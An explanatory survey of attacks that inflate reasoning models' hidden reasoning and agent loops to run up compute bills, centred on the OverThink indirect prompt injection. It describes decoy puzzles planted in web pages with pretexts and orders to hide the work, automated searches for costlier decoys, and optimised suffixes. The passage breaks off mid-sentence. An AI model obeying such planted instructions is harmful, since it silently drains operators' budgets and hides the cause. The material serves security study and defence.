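# Attacks that inflate hidden reasoning and agent loops to exhaust compute

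## What does hidden reasoning cost, and who pays for it?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate working before it answers. This working takes computing time, and the provider charges for it, usually without showing it to the customer. An output-inflation attack, or energy-latency attack, is an input built to make a model generate far more text than the task needs. It is called an overthinking attack if the extra text is in the working and the answer is unchanged. Attackers can also target agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly until a task is finished, and prolong the whole run instead of a single reply.

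Security researchers distinguish integrity attacks on machine learning, which make a system's output wrong, from availability attacks, which make the system slow, expensive or unusable. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys availability attacks on systems ranging from the object detectors in cars to chatbots, and finds that most use the same mechanism. An input of ordinary size causes some internal stage of the system to process many more items than a normal input would. The items are phantom objects in a car's detector and tokens in a language model.

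### How a model writes, and when it stops

Tokens are the units in which a language model reads and writes, often a word or a piece of one. The model generates them one at a time, running the network again on the text so far to produce each new token. It stops when it outputs a special end token or when the reply reaches a token cap, a fixed limit on how much one call may generate. Below the cap, the length of a reply depends on what the model writes, which depends on what it has read, and an attacker may have written some of that text.

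Every extra token requires another pass through the network, so time and energy rise at least in proportion to the length of the output. Each pass also has to refer back to the text already there, which, according to Gu and colleagues, adds computation per step that grows roughly in proportion to the length of the context, provided the system stores its earlier intermediate results. A detour of 7,000 tokens therefore means 7,000 more passes, with the later ones requiring somewhat more computation than the first.

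The caller can cap how many tokens a request generates. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, describes this cap as a hard limit on reasoning and answer combined. OpenAI offers the same control but warns that a call can hit the cap while the model is still reasoning, in which case the customer pays for the input and the reasoning and gets no visible reply. OpenAI therefore recommends setting aside at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when a developer starts working with these models. That is sensible for honest traffic, but it also leaves an attacker a lot of room to inflate the reasoning.

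### Reasoning tokens on the bill

Reasoning tokens are the tokens a model generates while working out its answer. OpenAI does not return them through its API, but it bills them as output and reports how many there were. It tells developers to expect anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands per response.

According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's main guide to the feature, customers can request a summary of the reasoning, written by a separate model, but no setting returns the raw text. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, return no reasoning by default. The customer pays for the full reasoning either way. Google charges for a Gemini response's output tokens plus its thinking tokens, and it also bills for the full thoughts when it returns only a summary. All three companies charge the output rate for hidden reasoning and report a token count instead of the full text.

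Hidden reasoning tokens can make up most of the bill. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the usage record of one call to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on a word problem. The prompt took 130 tokens and the output 2,950, of which 2,624 were reasoning and 326 were the answer the customer could read. The paper also cites an audit that put the hidden share above 90% for many leading models of the time. Customers who see only about a tenth of the output they pay for have little basis for judging how much is normal.

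Providers hide reasoning because long reasoning clutters a chat window and a competitor could train a model on it. Anthropic rejects requests to turn reasoning off on Claude Opus 5.5, as do OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra and Google on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Customers can only adjust an effort setting, which Anthropic describes as soft guidance. It changes how much the model tends to reason but does not guarantee a token count.

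### The agent loop

A chatbot may answer with one call. An agent needs many, because the model cannot run programs or open web pages itself. Anthropic describes the cycle from the application's side:

1. The application sends the user's message along with a list of available tools.
2. The model's reply ends in a request to use one of them.
3. The application runs the tool.
4. The application sends a new request that contains the conversation so far and the tool's result.

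The loop repeats until the model produces a reply that requests no tool. Current models can also reason about each tool result as it arrives. Anthropic notes that the first request after a user's message typically involves most of the reasoning, and that requests that only process a tool result may skip it.

Many of the tools, such as search or weather lookup, run on tool servers, which are separate programs often operated by other firms. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to these servers, governs how requests and results are sent. The host, the program that runs the agent, controls what happens to a result afterwards and usually keeps it in the conversation because later steps depend on it.

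In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) point to a weakness in how agent loops divide work between the model and the host. The model chooses the next tool based on the state of the task, and one step that looks useful leads to another, while the host keeps the running total of money spent. Unless the host gives the model that total or enforces a limit, nothing in the loop weighs the next step against its price.

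### Pricing one request

Providers charge separately for input and output, per million tokens. The cost of a task is the sum over all its calls:

C = Σ (pᵢ × r_in + oᵢ × r_out), for calls i = 1 to n

Here pᵢ is the number of input tokens in call i, oᵢ the number of output tokens with reasoning included, and r_in and r_out are the two prices. Zhang and colleagues use the same formula to price whole agent sessions. (Discounts for input that the provider has recently processed, and fees for particular tools, come on top and do not change the structure.)

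Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens in autumn 2026. A request with 1,000 tokens of input, 300 of reasoning and 100 of answer costs $0.012, made up of $0.004 for the input and $0.008 for the 400 output tokens. If something in the input pushes the reasoning to 7,300 tokens while the answer stays at 100, the output costs $0.148 and the request costs $0.152, so a 24-fold increase in reasoning raises the total cost about 13-fold.

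The bill grows by a smaller factor than the reasoning because the attack doesn't change the input or the answer. If reasoning makes up a share s of the normal bill and the attack multiplies the reasoning by A, the bill grows by a factor of 1 + s(A − 1). In the example, s is one half. Reading a long document lowers s and therefore the factor, as the next table shows. The table uses Anthropic's estimates of about 2,500 tokens for an average web page and 125,000 for a research paper PDF.

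| Input to the call | Bill with 300 reasoning tokens | Bill with 7,300 reasoning tokens | Growth of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-token prompt | $0.012 | $0.152 | 12.7-fold |
| The prompt and a web page | $0.022 | $0.162 | 7.4-fold |
| The prompt and a research paper | $0.512 | $0.652 | 1.3-fold |

The attacker adds the same $0.14 in every row, so a reported multiple on reasoning tokens can mean a large or negligible increase in the total bill, depending on what else the application sends. Anthropic prices a sample one-hour coding session on this model at $0.58, so one inflated reply would raise that cost by about 25%.

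Other price lists differ more in dollar amounts than in ratio. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50 and GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10, both again a ratio of five to one. The same attack on the short prompt would raise the cost of an Astra request from $0.03 to $0.38, still a 13-fold increase.

Reasoning can also keep costing money after the reply. Recent Claude models keep the reasoning from earlier turns in the conversation, and Anthropic bills it as input with each later request. The 7,000 surplus tokens would add $0.028 to each request at the full input price, or $0.0014 at the discounted price for stored input, $0.20 per million. At the discounted price, the initial charge for generating the tokens is the one that matters for most conversations.

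### Who pays

Suppose a user who pays a flat monthly fee, or nothing, asks an assistant what people are saying about a company's shares. The application behind the assistant searches the web, puts the pages it finds into a prompt and sends the prompt to a model provider, which charges the application's operator by the token. One of the pages contains text that an attacker wrote to lengthen the model's reasoning.

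The user gets a correct answer slightly late and pays the same fee. The application's operator pays $0.152 for the request instead of the expected $0.012, and at 1,000 such requests a day the daily bill rises from $12 to $152. *OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) treats the application as the target because the user has no reason to complain, and the operator, who does, doesn't read the answer. The attacker only has to edit one page, and that edit can work on any application that retrieves the page.

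The provider earns money on the surplus tokens, but it has a limited number of processors, and other customers wait while those processors work through useless reasoning. If the provider also runs the chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it bears the application's loss as well. Not all ChatGPT use is covered by a flat fee, however. OpenAI also publishes per-token rates, with the charge calculated by the formula above, and customers billed this way pay for the extra reasoning themselves.

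Denial of service means making a system slow or unavailable to its legitimate users. The classical version floods a network with traffic. Gu and colleagues stress that a latency attack can cause excess work with one well-formed request of normal size, so filters that count requests or measure their size let it through. The most similar older attacks use inputs crafted to trigger the worst-case running time of a sorting or text-matching routine.

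In a denial-of-wallet attack, the attacker spends little to trigger work that the victim must pay for. The term comes from research on cloud services that charge by use, and Zhang and colleagues applied it to agents. A victim without a spending limit keeps paying, but if there is a limit, the attack uses up the budget and the task stops unfinished, which is a denial of service.

OVERTHINK uses indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in outside content, such as a web page, that a model reads while serving someone else. The attacker plants puzzles in this content and never sends the application a message. The attack only reaches questions that depend on outside material, so it wouldn't affect a request for a story about unicorns.

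Researchers report the damage as an amplification factor, which is token use or spending under attack divided by the same quantity without the attack. The factor depends on which quantity is measured. In the worked example, the same attack has a factor of 24 for reasoning tokens and 13 for dollars. The baseline matters just as much. Zhang and colleagues report a maximum factor of 14,293, but they divide all the input tokens in a session by the input tokens of its first call. Even without an attack, a ten-call session that keeps its history would have a factor of at least 10 on that measure, because the opening prompt is sent ten times. Their figure measures how much a session grew after its first call, so it should not be compared with figures that measure an attacked run against a clean one.

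### From padded answers to padded reasoning

Attacks on output length are older than reasoning models. In 2021 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, inputs chosen to make a network use as much energy as possible. For text models, this partly meant longer output. Three years later, the Verbose Images attack made small changes to an image's pixels that delayed the end token, so that models describing the image wrote longer captions. Others tried the same with text prompts, or fine-tuned models on malicious data to get long replies. The drawback for attackers is that users can see the padding. Kumar and colleagues note that suppressing the end token in the final answer tends to produce long, incoherent text that a user can easily flag.

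Reasoning models removed that defect because the surplus text is now in the reasoning, which users don't read. With most commercial models, the application's developer can't read it either and receives a token count and an invoice instead.

An attack can also leave the answer correct. Sponge examples did not try to preserve the answer, but Kumar and colleagues make a correct answer part of the attacker's goal, along with getting past any filter that screens the input. Output quality is the most natural thing to monitor, but Gu and colleagues observe that a monitor that tracks only this may miss the attack. They suggest also watching timing, repetition and truncation.

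The third change concerns agents, where the cost can spread over many calls that each look ordinary. A token cap M limits the output of one call, so n calls can generate up to n × M tokens. Anthropic notes in its cost guidance that the cap applies separately to each request in a tool loop and so does not limit spending for the whole turn. With M at 16,000, the value in several of Anthropic's code samples, one call on Claude Opus 5.5 can cost at most $0.32 in output, and 25 calls can cost up to $8. These figures cover only output. The host also sends earlier tool results back to the model with each new request and pays for them again each time, which Zhang and colleagues call recursive rebilling. An output cap does not limit this cost.

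## How can planted text make a model reason longer yet answer correctly?

Kumar and colleagues published the OverThink attack in February 2025 and revised the paper a year later. The attacker gives the model a second task by planting a decoy problem, along with a pretext for solving it and an instruction not to show the work in the reply.

OverThink's planted text gives the model work to do, which lengthens reasoning much more than telling the model to think harder. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a study of how surrounding text changes the length of reasoning, a prompt that demanded maximum effort added only 10–15% on average. An attacker who pads a web page with filler may even shorten the reasoning. In the same study, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b wrote 24,180 reasoning tokens in the plain condition and 11,876 when the prompt also contained a long stretch of other text.

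### What the attacker controls and wants

In the basic version of the attack, the attacker can edit outside text that an application fetches, but does not know the user's question and cannot change the application's instructions or the model. While preparing the text, the attacker needs to query some reasoning model and compare token counts to find puzzles that use many reasoning tokens.

The attack must lengthen the reasoning, leave the answer unchanged and avoid triggering input filters, and these goals conflict. A bigger puzzle makes the model reason longer but is easier to detect, and an instruction to hide the working can lead the model to treat the text as suspicious.

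Kumar and colleagues scored the replies on accuracy and contextual correctness. Accuracy is the share of replies whose claims match the known answer. Contextual correctness is 1 if everything in the reply is relevant to the user's question, 0.5 if the reply mixes in material from the puzzle, and 0 if it is all about the puzzle. A language model scored both, and the researchers corrected its mistakes by hand.

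### Why a Sudoku costs more than an olympiad problem

The best decoys were Sudoku grids and exercises on Markov decision processes, which drew more reasoning than math olympiad problems. In a Markov decision process, an agent acts at each step, collects a reward, and moves the system to a new state, partly by chance. A typical exercise gives records of past runs and asks for the value of each state, which is the total reward to expect from there on, with rewards discounted by a fixed factor for each step of delay.

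Take a run that visits state A (reward 2), then B (reward 4), then A again (reward 8), with a discount factor of 0.5. From the first visit to A, the run is worth 2 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 6. From B it is worth 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8, and from the second visit to A it is worth 8. One standard method counts only the first visit to each state and values A at 6. Another averages over all visits and values A at 7.

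OverThink's standard exercise has three states and four runs, with 28 steps in all. The first-visit method needs 12 such sums and the every-visit method needs 28. A short program would finish in well under a second, but a language model reasoning in text has to write out the arithmetic, and may do so again to check it.

The researchers hypothesize that models reason longest about problems that break into many small steps, each of which they can check. A wrong digit in a Sudoku leads to a clash a few moves later, and the solver has to go back. An olympiad problem, however hard people find it, usually depends on a few ideas and gives the model less to check line by line.

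One of the failed decoys fits this hypothesis. When Kumar and colleagues made the exercise too elaborate, the model wrote that the full solution was too long, assumed that the different methods would agree and moved on, so its reasoning got shorter. Making a puzzle harder therefore doesn't reliably make the model reason longer.

### Keeping the puzzle out of the reply

A bare puzzle meets only the first of the three conditions. Kumar and colleagues tried one on o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, with five questions from FreshQA, a benchmark of factual questions linked to Wikipedia pages. The puzzle increased reasoning from 922 tokens to 6,110. The reply also grew from 221 tokens to 1,008, accuracy fell from 100% to 40%, and contextual correctness fell to 50%, because the model wrote about the puzzle in its answer. Two approaches without a puzzle shortened the reasoning, to 717 tokens with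 vaguer wording and to 589 with an automatic prompt optimiser meant to lengthen it.

Ordering the model to solve a puzzle silently doesn't work well, because models tended to ignore hidden tasks that came with no stated reason. The planted text therefore gave a plausible pretext for the puzzle and made a small part of the reply, such as a single word, depend on the solution. This gave the model a reason to finish the calculation.

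The pretext for the planted maths task strongly affected whether the model did it. In one test, the user asked who had committed the murder in a short story. With one version of the instruction, the model judged the maths task inappropriate, suspected an attempt to make it do something unusual, and named the murderer from the story alone. Kumar and colleagues write that this version "often" triggered suspicion, but they give no rate. With a better-balanced version, the model remarked that the prompt was strange but still did the whole calculation.

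Deciding what to do about the puzzle also takes tokens. DeepSeek-R1, an open model, used 2,228 reasoning tokens on a question about the first animal to land on the Moon, and 8,717 when the document contained a decoy puzzle. In the longer trace, it repeatedly considers whether the puzzle is part of the user's request before starting the arithmetic.

### General and fitted injections

Kumar and colleagues built two kinds of planted text. A general injection is the same block of text for every document, written without knowledge of the question. It is easy to spread over thousands of pages, but a filter that looks for foreign material can find it because it is unrelated to the surrounding text. A fitted injection matches the subject of its document and makes information that readers need appear to depend on solving the puzzle, so a filter that removes the puzzle may also remove something useful.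 Fitted injections take more effort to write for each page, so the researchers recommend them for pages that many applications are likely to fetch.

The example question asks in which year a human first landed on Mars, which falsely assumes that someone has. With a clean article, the model used 384 reasoning tokens. The fitted injection raised that to 5,888 and the general one to 10,624, but each time the model correctly answered that nobody has landed there.

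The fitted example has a drawback that the scores don't reflect. Its planted text supplied two possible answers, and the puzzle only determined which one to use. Both were true, so the reply counted as correct. An attacker could presumably supply false answers instead, so this form of the attack keeps the reply correct only if the attacker chooses true ones.

### Searching for costlier decoys

A language model gives replies of different lengths to the same prompt, so one call is a poor measure of how much reasoning a decoy causes. Kumar and colleagues treat the search for better decoys as a bandit problem, in which each call tests one decoy and the reward is the number of reasoning tokens. The searcher has to divide a limited number of calls between decoys that have produced long reasoning so far and new ones that might produce more.

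The score of a decoy d is

Q(d) = E[log R(q, d + z)]

where q is a dummy question, z a dummy document, R the number of reasoning tokens, and E the average over repeated calls. The logarithm keeps a single freak result from dominating. Suppose one decoy draws 5,000 tokens on each of three calls, and another draws 2,000, 2,000 and 14,000. The plain average favours the erratic decoy, at 6,000. On the log scale its score corresponds to about 3,800 tokens, and the steady decoy wins.

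The search, which the researchers call ICL-Evolve, runs in rounds:

1. It scores a starting set of decoys, each over several calls.
2. It turns the scores into shares of the total, keeps the best decoys until their shares add up to a set threshold, and draws a few of them at random, with better ones more likely.
3. It shows these to a language model as examples and asks for new variants.
4. It scores the variants, adds them to the set and starts the next round.

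After a fixed number of rounds, the search selects the highest-scoring decoy. Early variants were too similar and the search stalled, so the researchers had the generating model estimate each variant's probability and return only unlikely ones. Results were most stable with two to four examples per round and varied widely with one or five.

The search works much better when it starts from an effective hand-written text. On o1, the search alone multiplied the amount of reasoning by about 1.5, the hand-written general injection alone by 9.7, and the two together by 18. The researchers suggest that the hand-written text narrows the space the search has to cover.

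### Results on five questions

The table shows average reasoning tokens on five FreshQA questions when the decoy was the exercise on Markov decision processes. The factors are ratios of these token counts.

| Attack | o1, tokens | o1, factor | DeepSeek-R1, tokens | DeepSeek-R1, factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 751 | 1 | 711 | 1 |
| Fitted | 1,711 | 2.3 | 1,868 | 2.6 |
| General | 7,313 | 9.7 | 2,872 | 4.0 |
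| Fitted, with search | 5,850 | 7.8 | 6,980 | 9.8 |
| General, with search | 13,555 | 18.0 | 7,489 | 10.5 |

Two of the factors that Kumar and colleagues report for DeepSeek-R1 don't match their own token counts. They report 4.8 for the fitted attack, but the counts work out to 2.6. For the fitted attack with search, they report 5.9, but the counts work out to 9.8. These look like errors, because the other factors in the table are plain ratios of the averages. With the corrected factors, a fitted injection after a search increases DeepSeek-R1's token use nearly as much as a general one.

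Five questions is a small sample, and token counts vary widely between them. Without an attack, o1 averages 751 tokens with a standard deviation of 410, and DeepSeek-R1 averages 711 with a standard deviation of 635. In the paper's tables, o1's average on FreshQA without an attack is 922, 751 or 570 tokens, depending on the questions. Relative to those averages, the same 13,555 tokens would be a 15-, 18- or 24-fold increase.

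The o1 runs also differ in more than the decoy. Clean prompts averaged 7,899 input tokens and prompts in the strongest attack averaged 11,191, but the basic general injection adds only about 340. Most of the extra input must be something else, probably longer articles. This mismatch probably did not cause the longer reasoning, because *Reasoning Shift* suggests that longer input tends to shorten reasoning, though that study used a different model and different conditions.

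Planted text that the researchers optimised against one model also worked on others, again in tests on a handful of questions. Text tuned on o1 multiplied DeepSeek-R1's reasoning by 12, more than the 10.5 from text tuned on DeepSeek-R1. Text tuned on DeepSeek-R1 multiplied o1's reasoning by 11.4, but text tuned on o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, multiplied it by only 2.9.

The DeepSeek-R1 result is the worrying one for defenders because anyone can run that model on their own hardware. An attacker could do the whole search in private, then use the text it found against a commercial model. On o1, that text would reach 11.4, compared with 9.7 for the hand-written injection, and o1's provider would have seen no unusual traffic beforehand.

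### Nine models and 350 questions

For the larger test, Kumar and colleagues ran the general injection on nine models, without the search, which would have cost too much at that scale. They used 100 questions from FreshQA, 100 from SQuAD and 150 from MuSR. SQuAD questions are about short Wikipedia passages, averaging under 120 tokens. MuSR questions require reasoning about stories of several hundred words. Some stories are murder mysteries, and others require the model to work out where a character would look for an object or how to assign people to tasks.

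The table below shows FreshQA and SQuAD, with factors recomputed from the token counts.

| Model | FreshQA, clean → attacked | Added | Factor | SQuAD, clean → attacked | Added | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 | 6,580 | 13 | 160 → 7,440 | 7,280 | 46 |
| o3-mini | 560 → 2,180 | 1,620 | 4 | 140 → 4,900 | 4,760 | 35 |
| o4-mini | 100 → 3,680 | 3,580 | 37 | 390 → 3,310 | 2,920 | 8 |
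| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 | 3,050 | 6 | 150 → 2,940 | 2,790 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 | 2,640 | 6 | 220 → 4,450 | 4,230 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 | 5,370 | 13 | 160 → 6,120 | 5,960 | 38 |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 | 1,370 | 5 | 140 → 2,870 | 2,730 | 20 |
| Grok | 960 → 10,590 | 9,630 | 11 | 430 → 11,730 | 11,300 | 27 |
| Mistral | 1,050 → 3,600 | 2,550 | 3 | 260 → 3,490 | 3,230 | 13 |

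The o4-mini row seems to contain an error. Kumar and colleagues report factors of 9 on FreshQA and 36 on SQuAD, but the token counts give roughly the reverse. Swapping the two clean baselines gives factors of 9 and 33, close to the reported ones. Claude 3.7's token counts for two of the MuSR tasks are also identical, although the other models' counts differ between those tasks, so one set is probably a copy of the other.

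The attack increased o1's token use 46-fold on SQuAD and 13-fold on FreshQA, adding about 7,000 tokens both times. The planted puzzle is the same whatever the user asks, so the tokens o1 uses on it are added to those it uses on the question. If the attack adds D tokens to a normal run of B tokens, the factor is 1 + D/B. With D at 7,000, a normal run of 160 tokens gives a factor of 45, one of 570 tokens gives 13, and one of 1,300 tokens gives 6. The measured factor was also 6 on the murder mysteries, where o1 normally uses 1,300 tokens.

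The gap between the two benchmarks is even wider in cost, because a FreshQA prompt includes a long article that makes the request expensive even without the attack. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, which is a common ratio, o1's token counts imply that the attack makes the bill about 4 times as high on FreshQA and 34 times as high on SQuAD. At current Claude Opus 5.5 rates, the attack would add $0.13 to a FreshQA request and $0.15 to a SQuAD request.

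Ranking the models by added tokens instead of by factor also changes their order. Kumar and colleagues regard Mistral's model as the most robust on FreshQA and SQuAD because it has the smallest factors, but it already reasons at length on clean documents, which lowers those factors. Claude 3.7 added fewer tokens than Mistral's model on both benchmarks, and Grok added more than any other model, including o1, which has the headline factor.

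The number of added tokens can vary by task. DeepSeek-R1 added 4,230 tokens on SQuAD but only 160 to 330 on the three MuSR tasks. A few hundred tokens leave little room for 28 steps of arithmetic, so the model probably skipped the puzzle in most of the MuSR stories. The researchers interpret the smaller increase as greater robustness on tasks of this kind. It could also be that a long story makes the model less likely to work on an unrelated puzzle, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

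### Do the answers really stay correct?

Contextual correctness stayed between 93% and 100% everywhere, so the puzzle almost never appeared in the replies. Accuracy on SQuAD was nearly as stable. Only Grok's changed by more than one percentage point, falling from 100% to 90%.

But SQuAD and FreshQA are easy tests of whether a model still answers correctly under attack. Kumar and colleagues point out that models may have learned many of these facts in training and can answer without reading the document. They chose MuSR because its answers exist only in the stories. On its murder mysteries, the attack lowered accuracy in eight of the nine models. The average drop across all nine was 5 to 6 points, and Claude 3.7 fell from 80% to 66%.

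Across all 45 combinations of model and task, accuracy fell in 30, rose in 9 and stayed the same in 6, with an average loss of about 2 points. Any single change could be chance at this sample size, but the overall pattern suggests that the planted text slightly reduces accuracy. An operator would be unlikely to notice the drop.

### The ChatGPT test

Kumar and colleagues also tested a live product, ChatGPT, by giving it a file about Mars landings and asking who was the first person to land there. With the clean file, it reasoned for 11 seconds and replied that no human had done so. With a decoy in the file, it gave the same answer after 93 seconds, 8.5 times as long. This ratio comes from a single question, so it illustrates the slowdown but doesn't estimate its typical size.

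The attack left traces. The reply ended with an out-of-place "true" left over from the puzzle. The reasoning summary, which ChatGPT users can open, included a fairly long description of the calculation, with its state values, and identified it as a separate task from the question about Mars. An application that calls a model through an API without requesting the summary would not show its users this description.

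### Reaching the model, and newer models

In the large test, Kumar and colleagues fetched the document for each question and then inserted the decoy. The experiment therefore shows what happens once planted text reaches the model, but not how often it would get there. *CODE* (2026), a later paper on overthinking attacks, criticizes prompt-injection methods like OverThink for working at the surface level and lacking a link between how a system retrieves documents and how the model reasons about them.

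The objection is strongest for systems that split documents into passages and give the model only those that resemble the question. A passage of arithmetic about abstract states is unlike any ordinary question, so such a system might never select it. The objection is weaker when an assistant reads a whole page, as in the ChatGPT test. A fitted injection, which is about the same subject as the document, should also have a better chance of being selected, but the tests did not measure this.

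Kumar and colleagues report that newer generations of reasoning models cost much more per token and use up to 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens, and conclude that these models are more vulnerable. Their own nine-model test gives that conclusion little support, because GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in it, added fewer tokens than o1 on every task. All the models they name in the comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released successors.

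The same team has since planted decoys in images and in the files that coding agents read, where reasoning rose by up to 17 times.

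## What else lengthens reasoning besides a planted puzzle?

Reasoning models write more than they need to even when nobody attacks them. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) measured this excess in five models that work with images. They cut off each model's reasoning at every line break and appended a fixed phrase that made the model answer immediately. The earliest cut that produced the right answer marks how much reasoning the model needed, and everything after it is overthinking.

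Verbose overthinking is surplus reasoning that only wastes tokens, because the model still ends with the right answer. In harmful overthinking, the model reaches the right answer, keeps reasoning and ends with a wrong one.

On six benchmarks of questions about images, the models needed little or no reasoning for most of the questions they could solve. One model, MM-Eureka, scored 75.8% on the multiple-choice benchmark VMCBench with no reasoning and 76.4% with its usual reasoning of about 20 steps. Stopping at the earliest correct point would have given 86.0%. Reasoning helped on MathVerse, a harder maths benchmark, where it raised the same model's score from 38.6% to 48.2%, but stopping at the earliest correct point would have given 59.5%. The average gain from stopping at that point was nearly 10 points. Text-only models showed the same pattern.

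Nobody can use this stopping rule in practice, because it requires knowing the correct answer. It also makes models that switch between guesses look better than they are, because they get a chance to be right at every cut. Caldarella and colleagues point out that lucky guesses should be most common on multiple-choice questions, yet harmful overthinking affected 24% of free-form questions and 11% of multiple-choice ones. This weakens the luck explanation but doesn't rule it out.

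An attacker who wants to go unnoticed needs the verbose kind of overthinking, because extra reasoning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. An attack's effect on accuracy therefore matters as much as its effect on length, but several of the studies below measured only length.

### Questions that have no answer

Reasoning models tend to keep working on a problem that has no solution instead of pointing out that something is missing. *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, ICML 2026) automates the search for such problems. The attacker only needs to send prompts and see the replies.

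The search is a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the best ones so far:

1. A language model splits each of ten maths problems into a list of premises and a final question.
2. The attacker sends every problem to the target model and scores the reply.
3. The best problems pass to the next round unchanged. The algorithm draws parents for the others at random, favouring high scores.
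4. It swaps the final questions of two parents, or one premise from each. Sometimes it also deletes a premise or inserts one from another problem.
5. After five rounds, or about 60 queries, the attacker keeps the problem with the highest score.

One of the resulting problems describes roses in a vase and then asks how many pencils and crayons someone has. Each sentence could come from an ordinary school maths problem, but the question is unrelated to the premises.

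The score is

f = α × L + (1 − α) × H

where L is the length of the reasoning and H counts words of hesitation, such as "wait" and "maybe". The algorithm first puts both on a common scale within each round. Counting hesitation helped a lot. With α at 0.7, replies on MATH, a set of competition problems, averaged 18,315 tokens, compared with 6,258 when the search looked only at length. OpenAI's o3 hides its reasoning, and the researchers don't explain how they counted these words for that model.

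The table shows average output tokens for clean and evolved problems, with factors computed from the counts. SVAMP and GSM8K are sets of school word problems.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-Thinking | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 202 → 3,589 (17.8×) | 634 → 5,447 (8.6×) | 239 → 3,346 (14.0×) | 455 → 594 (1.3×) |
| GSM8K | 343 → 4,121 (12.0×) | 765 → 4,082 (5.3×) | 367 → 1,405 (3.8×) | 530 → 987 (1.9×) |
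| MATH | 355 → 8,817 (24.8×) | 3,618 → 13,007 (3.6×) | 416 → 1,618 (3.9×) | 2,889 → 12,147 (4.2×) |

Wang and colleagues report a peak increase in output length of 26.1 times. That figure divides DeepSeek-R1's longest reply to an evolved MATH problem, 12,206 tokens, by its longest reply to a clean one, 467. The ratio of averages is nearly as high, at 24.8, but its baseline is unusually low. In another test in the same paper, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,259 tokens on clean MATH problems, and against that baseline the factor would be 7. The researchers also repeated the search ten times from different starting problems, and average output grew 8 to 11 times, which is a better estimate than the peak, although they don't name the model they used.

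They also compare their method with problems from which other researchers had removed a premise by hand, and report a gain of only 3.2 times for those. But the hand-made problems reached 14.5 on the measure that gave the 26.1 figure. Across the ten repeated runs, the genetic algorithm's problems drew replies two to three times as long as the hand-made ones did. So a large part of the effect comes from asking something unanswerable, which requires no algorithm.

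The longest replies in two of the tests stopped at exactly 32,768 tokens, so they probably hit a token cap. Wang and colleagues don't report accuracy, and most of these problems have no correct answer to check against.

An attacker can also run the search on a small open model and reuse the resulting problems against larger ones. Problems evolved on Qwen3-14B lengthened the replies of the four larger models by 1.7 to 9 times. On MATH, they made DeepSeek-R1's replies longer than problems evolved on DeepSeek-R1 itself did, which suggests that the choice of starting problems matters at least as much as the target.

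### Ten tokens fitted to an open model

*Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves the question intact and appends ten tokens that an optimiser picks. It assumes white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's weights and can compute how a change in the input changes the output. In practice, this restricts the search for tokens to open models.

The optimiser tries to minimise a loss, a number that falls as the model's behaviour approaches what the attacker wants. The loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

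L = α × L_PCE + β × L_ER + γ × L_DT

with weights of 1, 50 and 1.

- The priority cross-entropy loss, L_PCE, pulls the model towards a long sample solution of up to 3,000 tokens, which the researchers got from the same model with a prompt tuned for length. Most words in such a solution are predictable from the words before them, so the loss counts only the 1% of tokens that depend most on the prompt.
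- The excessive reasoning loss, L_ER, makes the model more likely to write the five tokens that most often open sentences in long reasoning. Many of them start a new line of thought.
- The delayed termination loss, L_DT, makes the model less likely to write the markers that end the reasoning and the reply.

To find the tokens that depend on the prompt, the researchers compare each token's probability with and without it:

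S = log p(token | prompt, text so far) − log p(token | text so far)

A high S means the model would have been very unlikely to write the token without the prompt. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which contradicts its description.) On one model, restricting the loss to the top 1% raised reasoning from 660 tokens to 1,100, and adding the other two terms raised it to 1,914.

The optimiser then improves the ten tokens over 1,000 steps for each question, using the model's gradients at each step to find replacements likely to reduce the loss.

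Si and colleagues tested two small versions of DeepSeek-R1, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, with 50 questions from each of two school-maths benchmarks. On GSM8K, the Llama version's reasoning grew from 574 to 1,914 tokens (3.3 times) and the Qwen version's from 169 to 1,531 (9.1 times). The visible answers shrank, so total output grew only 2.5 and 3.6 times, respectively. On the other benchmark, reasoning grew 4.6 and 3.8 times.

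Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 70% to 92% for the Llama version and from 82% to 88% for the Qwen version. On the other benchmark, one model gained a question and the other lost one. The researchers suggest that the extra reasoning helped the models. This seems to conflict with the harmful overthinking that Caldarella and colleagues found, but these small models reason briefly on clean questions and may have had room to improve. The attack also steers the model towards a fuller solution of the same question, which could itself improve accuracy.

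The suffixes transferred unevenly to other models. Those fitted to the Qwen version lengthened the reasoning of o1-mini and o3-mini by 2.9 and 2.6 times, but that of the full DeepSeek-R1 by only 1.2 times. Those fitted to the Llama version slightly shortened DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Si and colleagues attribute this to DeepSeek-R1 sharing a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, with Qwen but not with Llama. That can't fully explain the results, since the Llama suffixes worked on the two OpenAI models.

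### Searching through a public interface

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, search without any access to the model's weights. The difficulty is that text moves in jumps, since swapping one word can change a reply completely, while efficient search methods need a space in which small steps have small effects. They therefore search over a list of 20 numbers:

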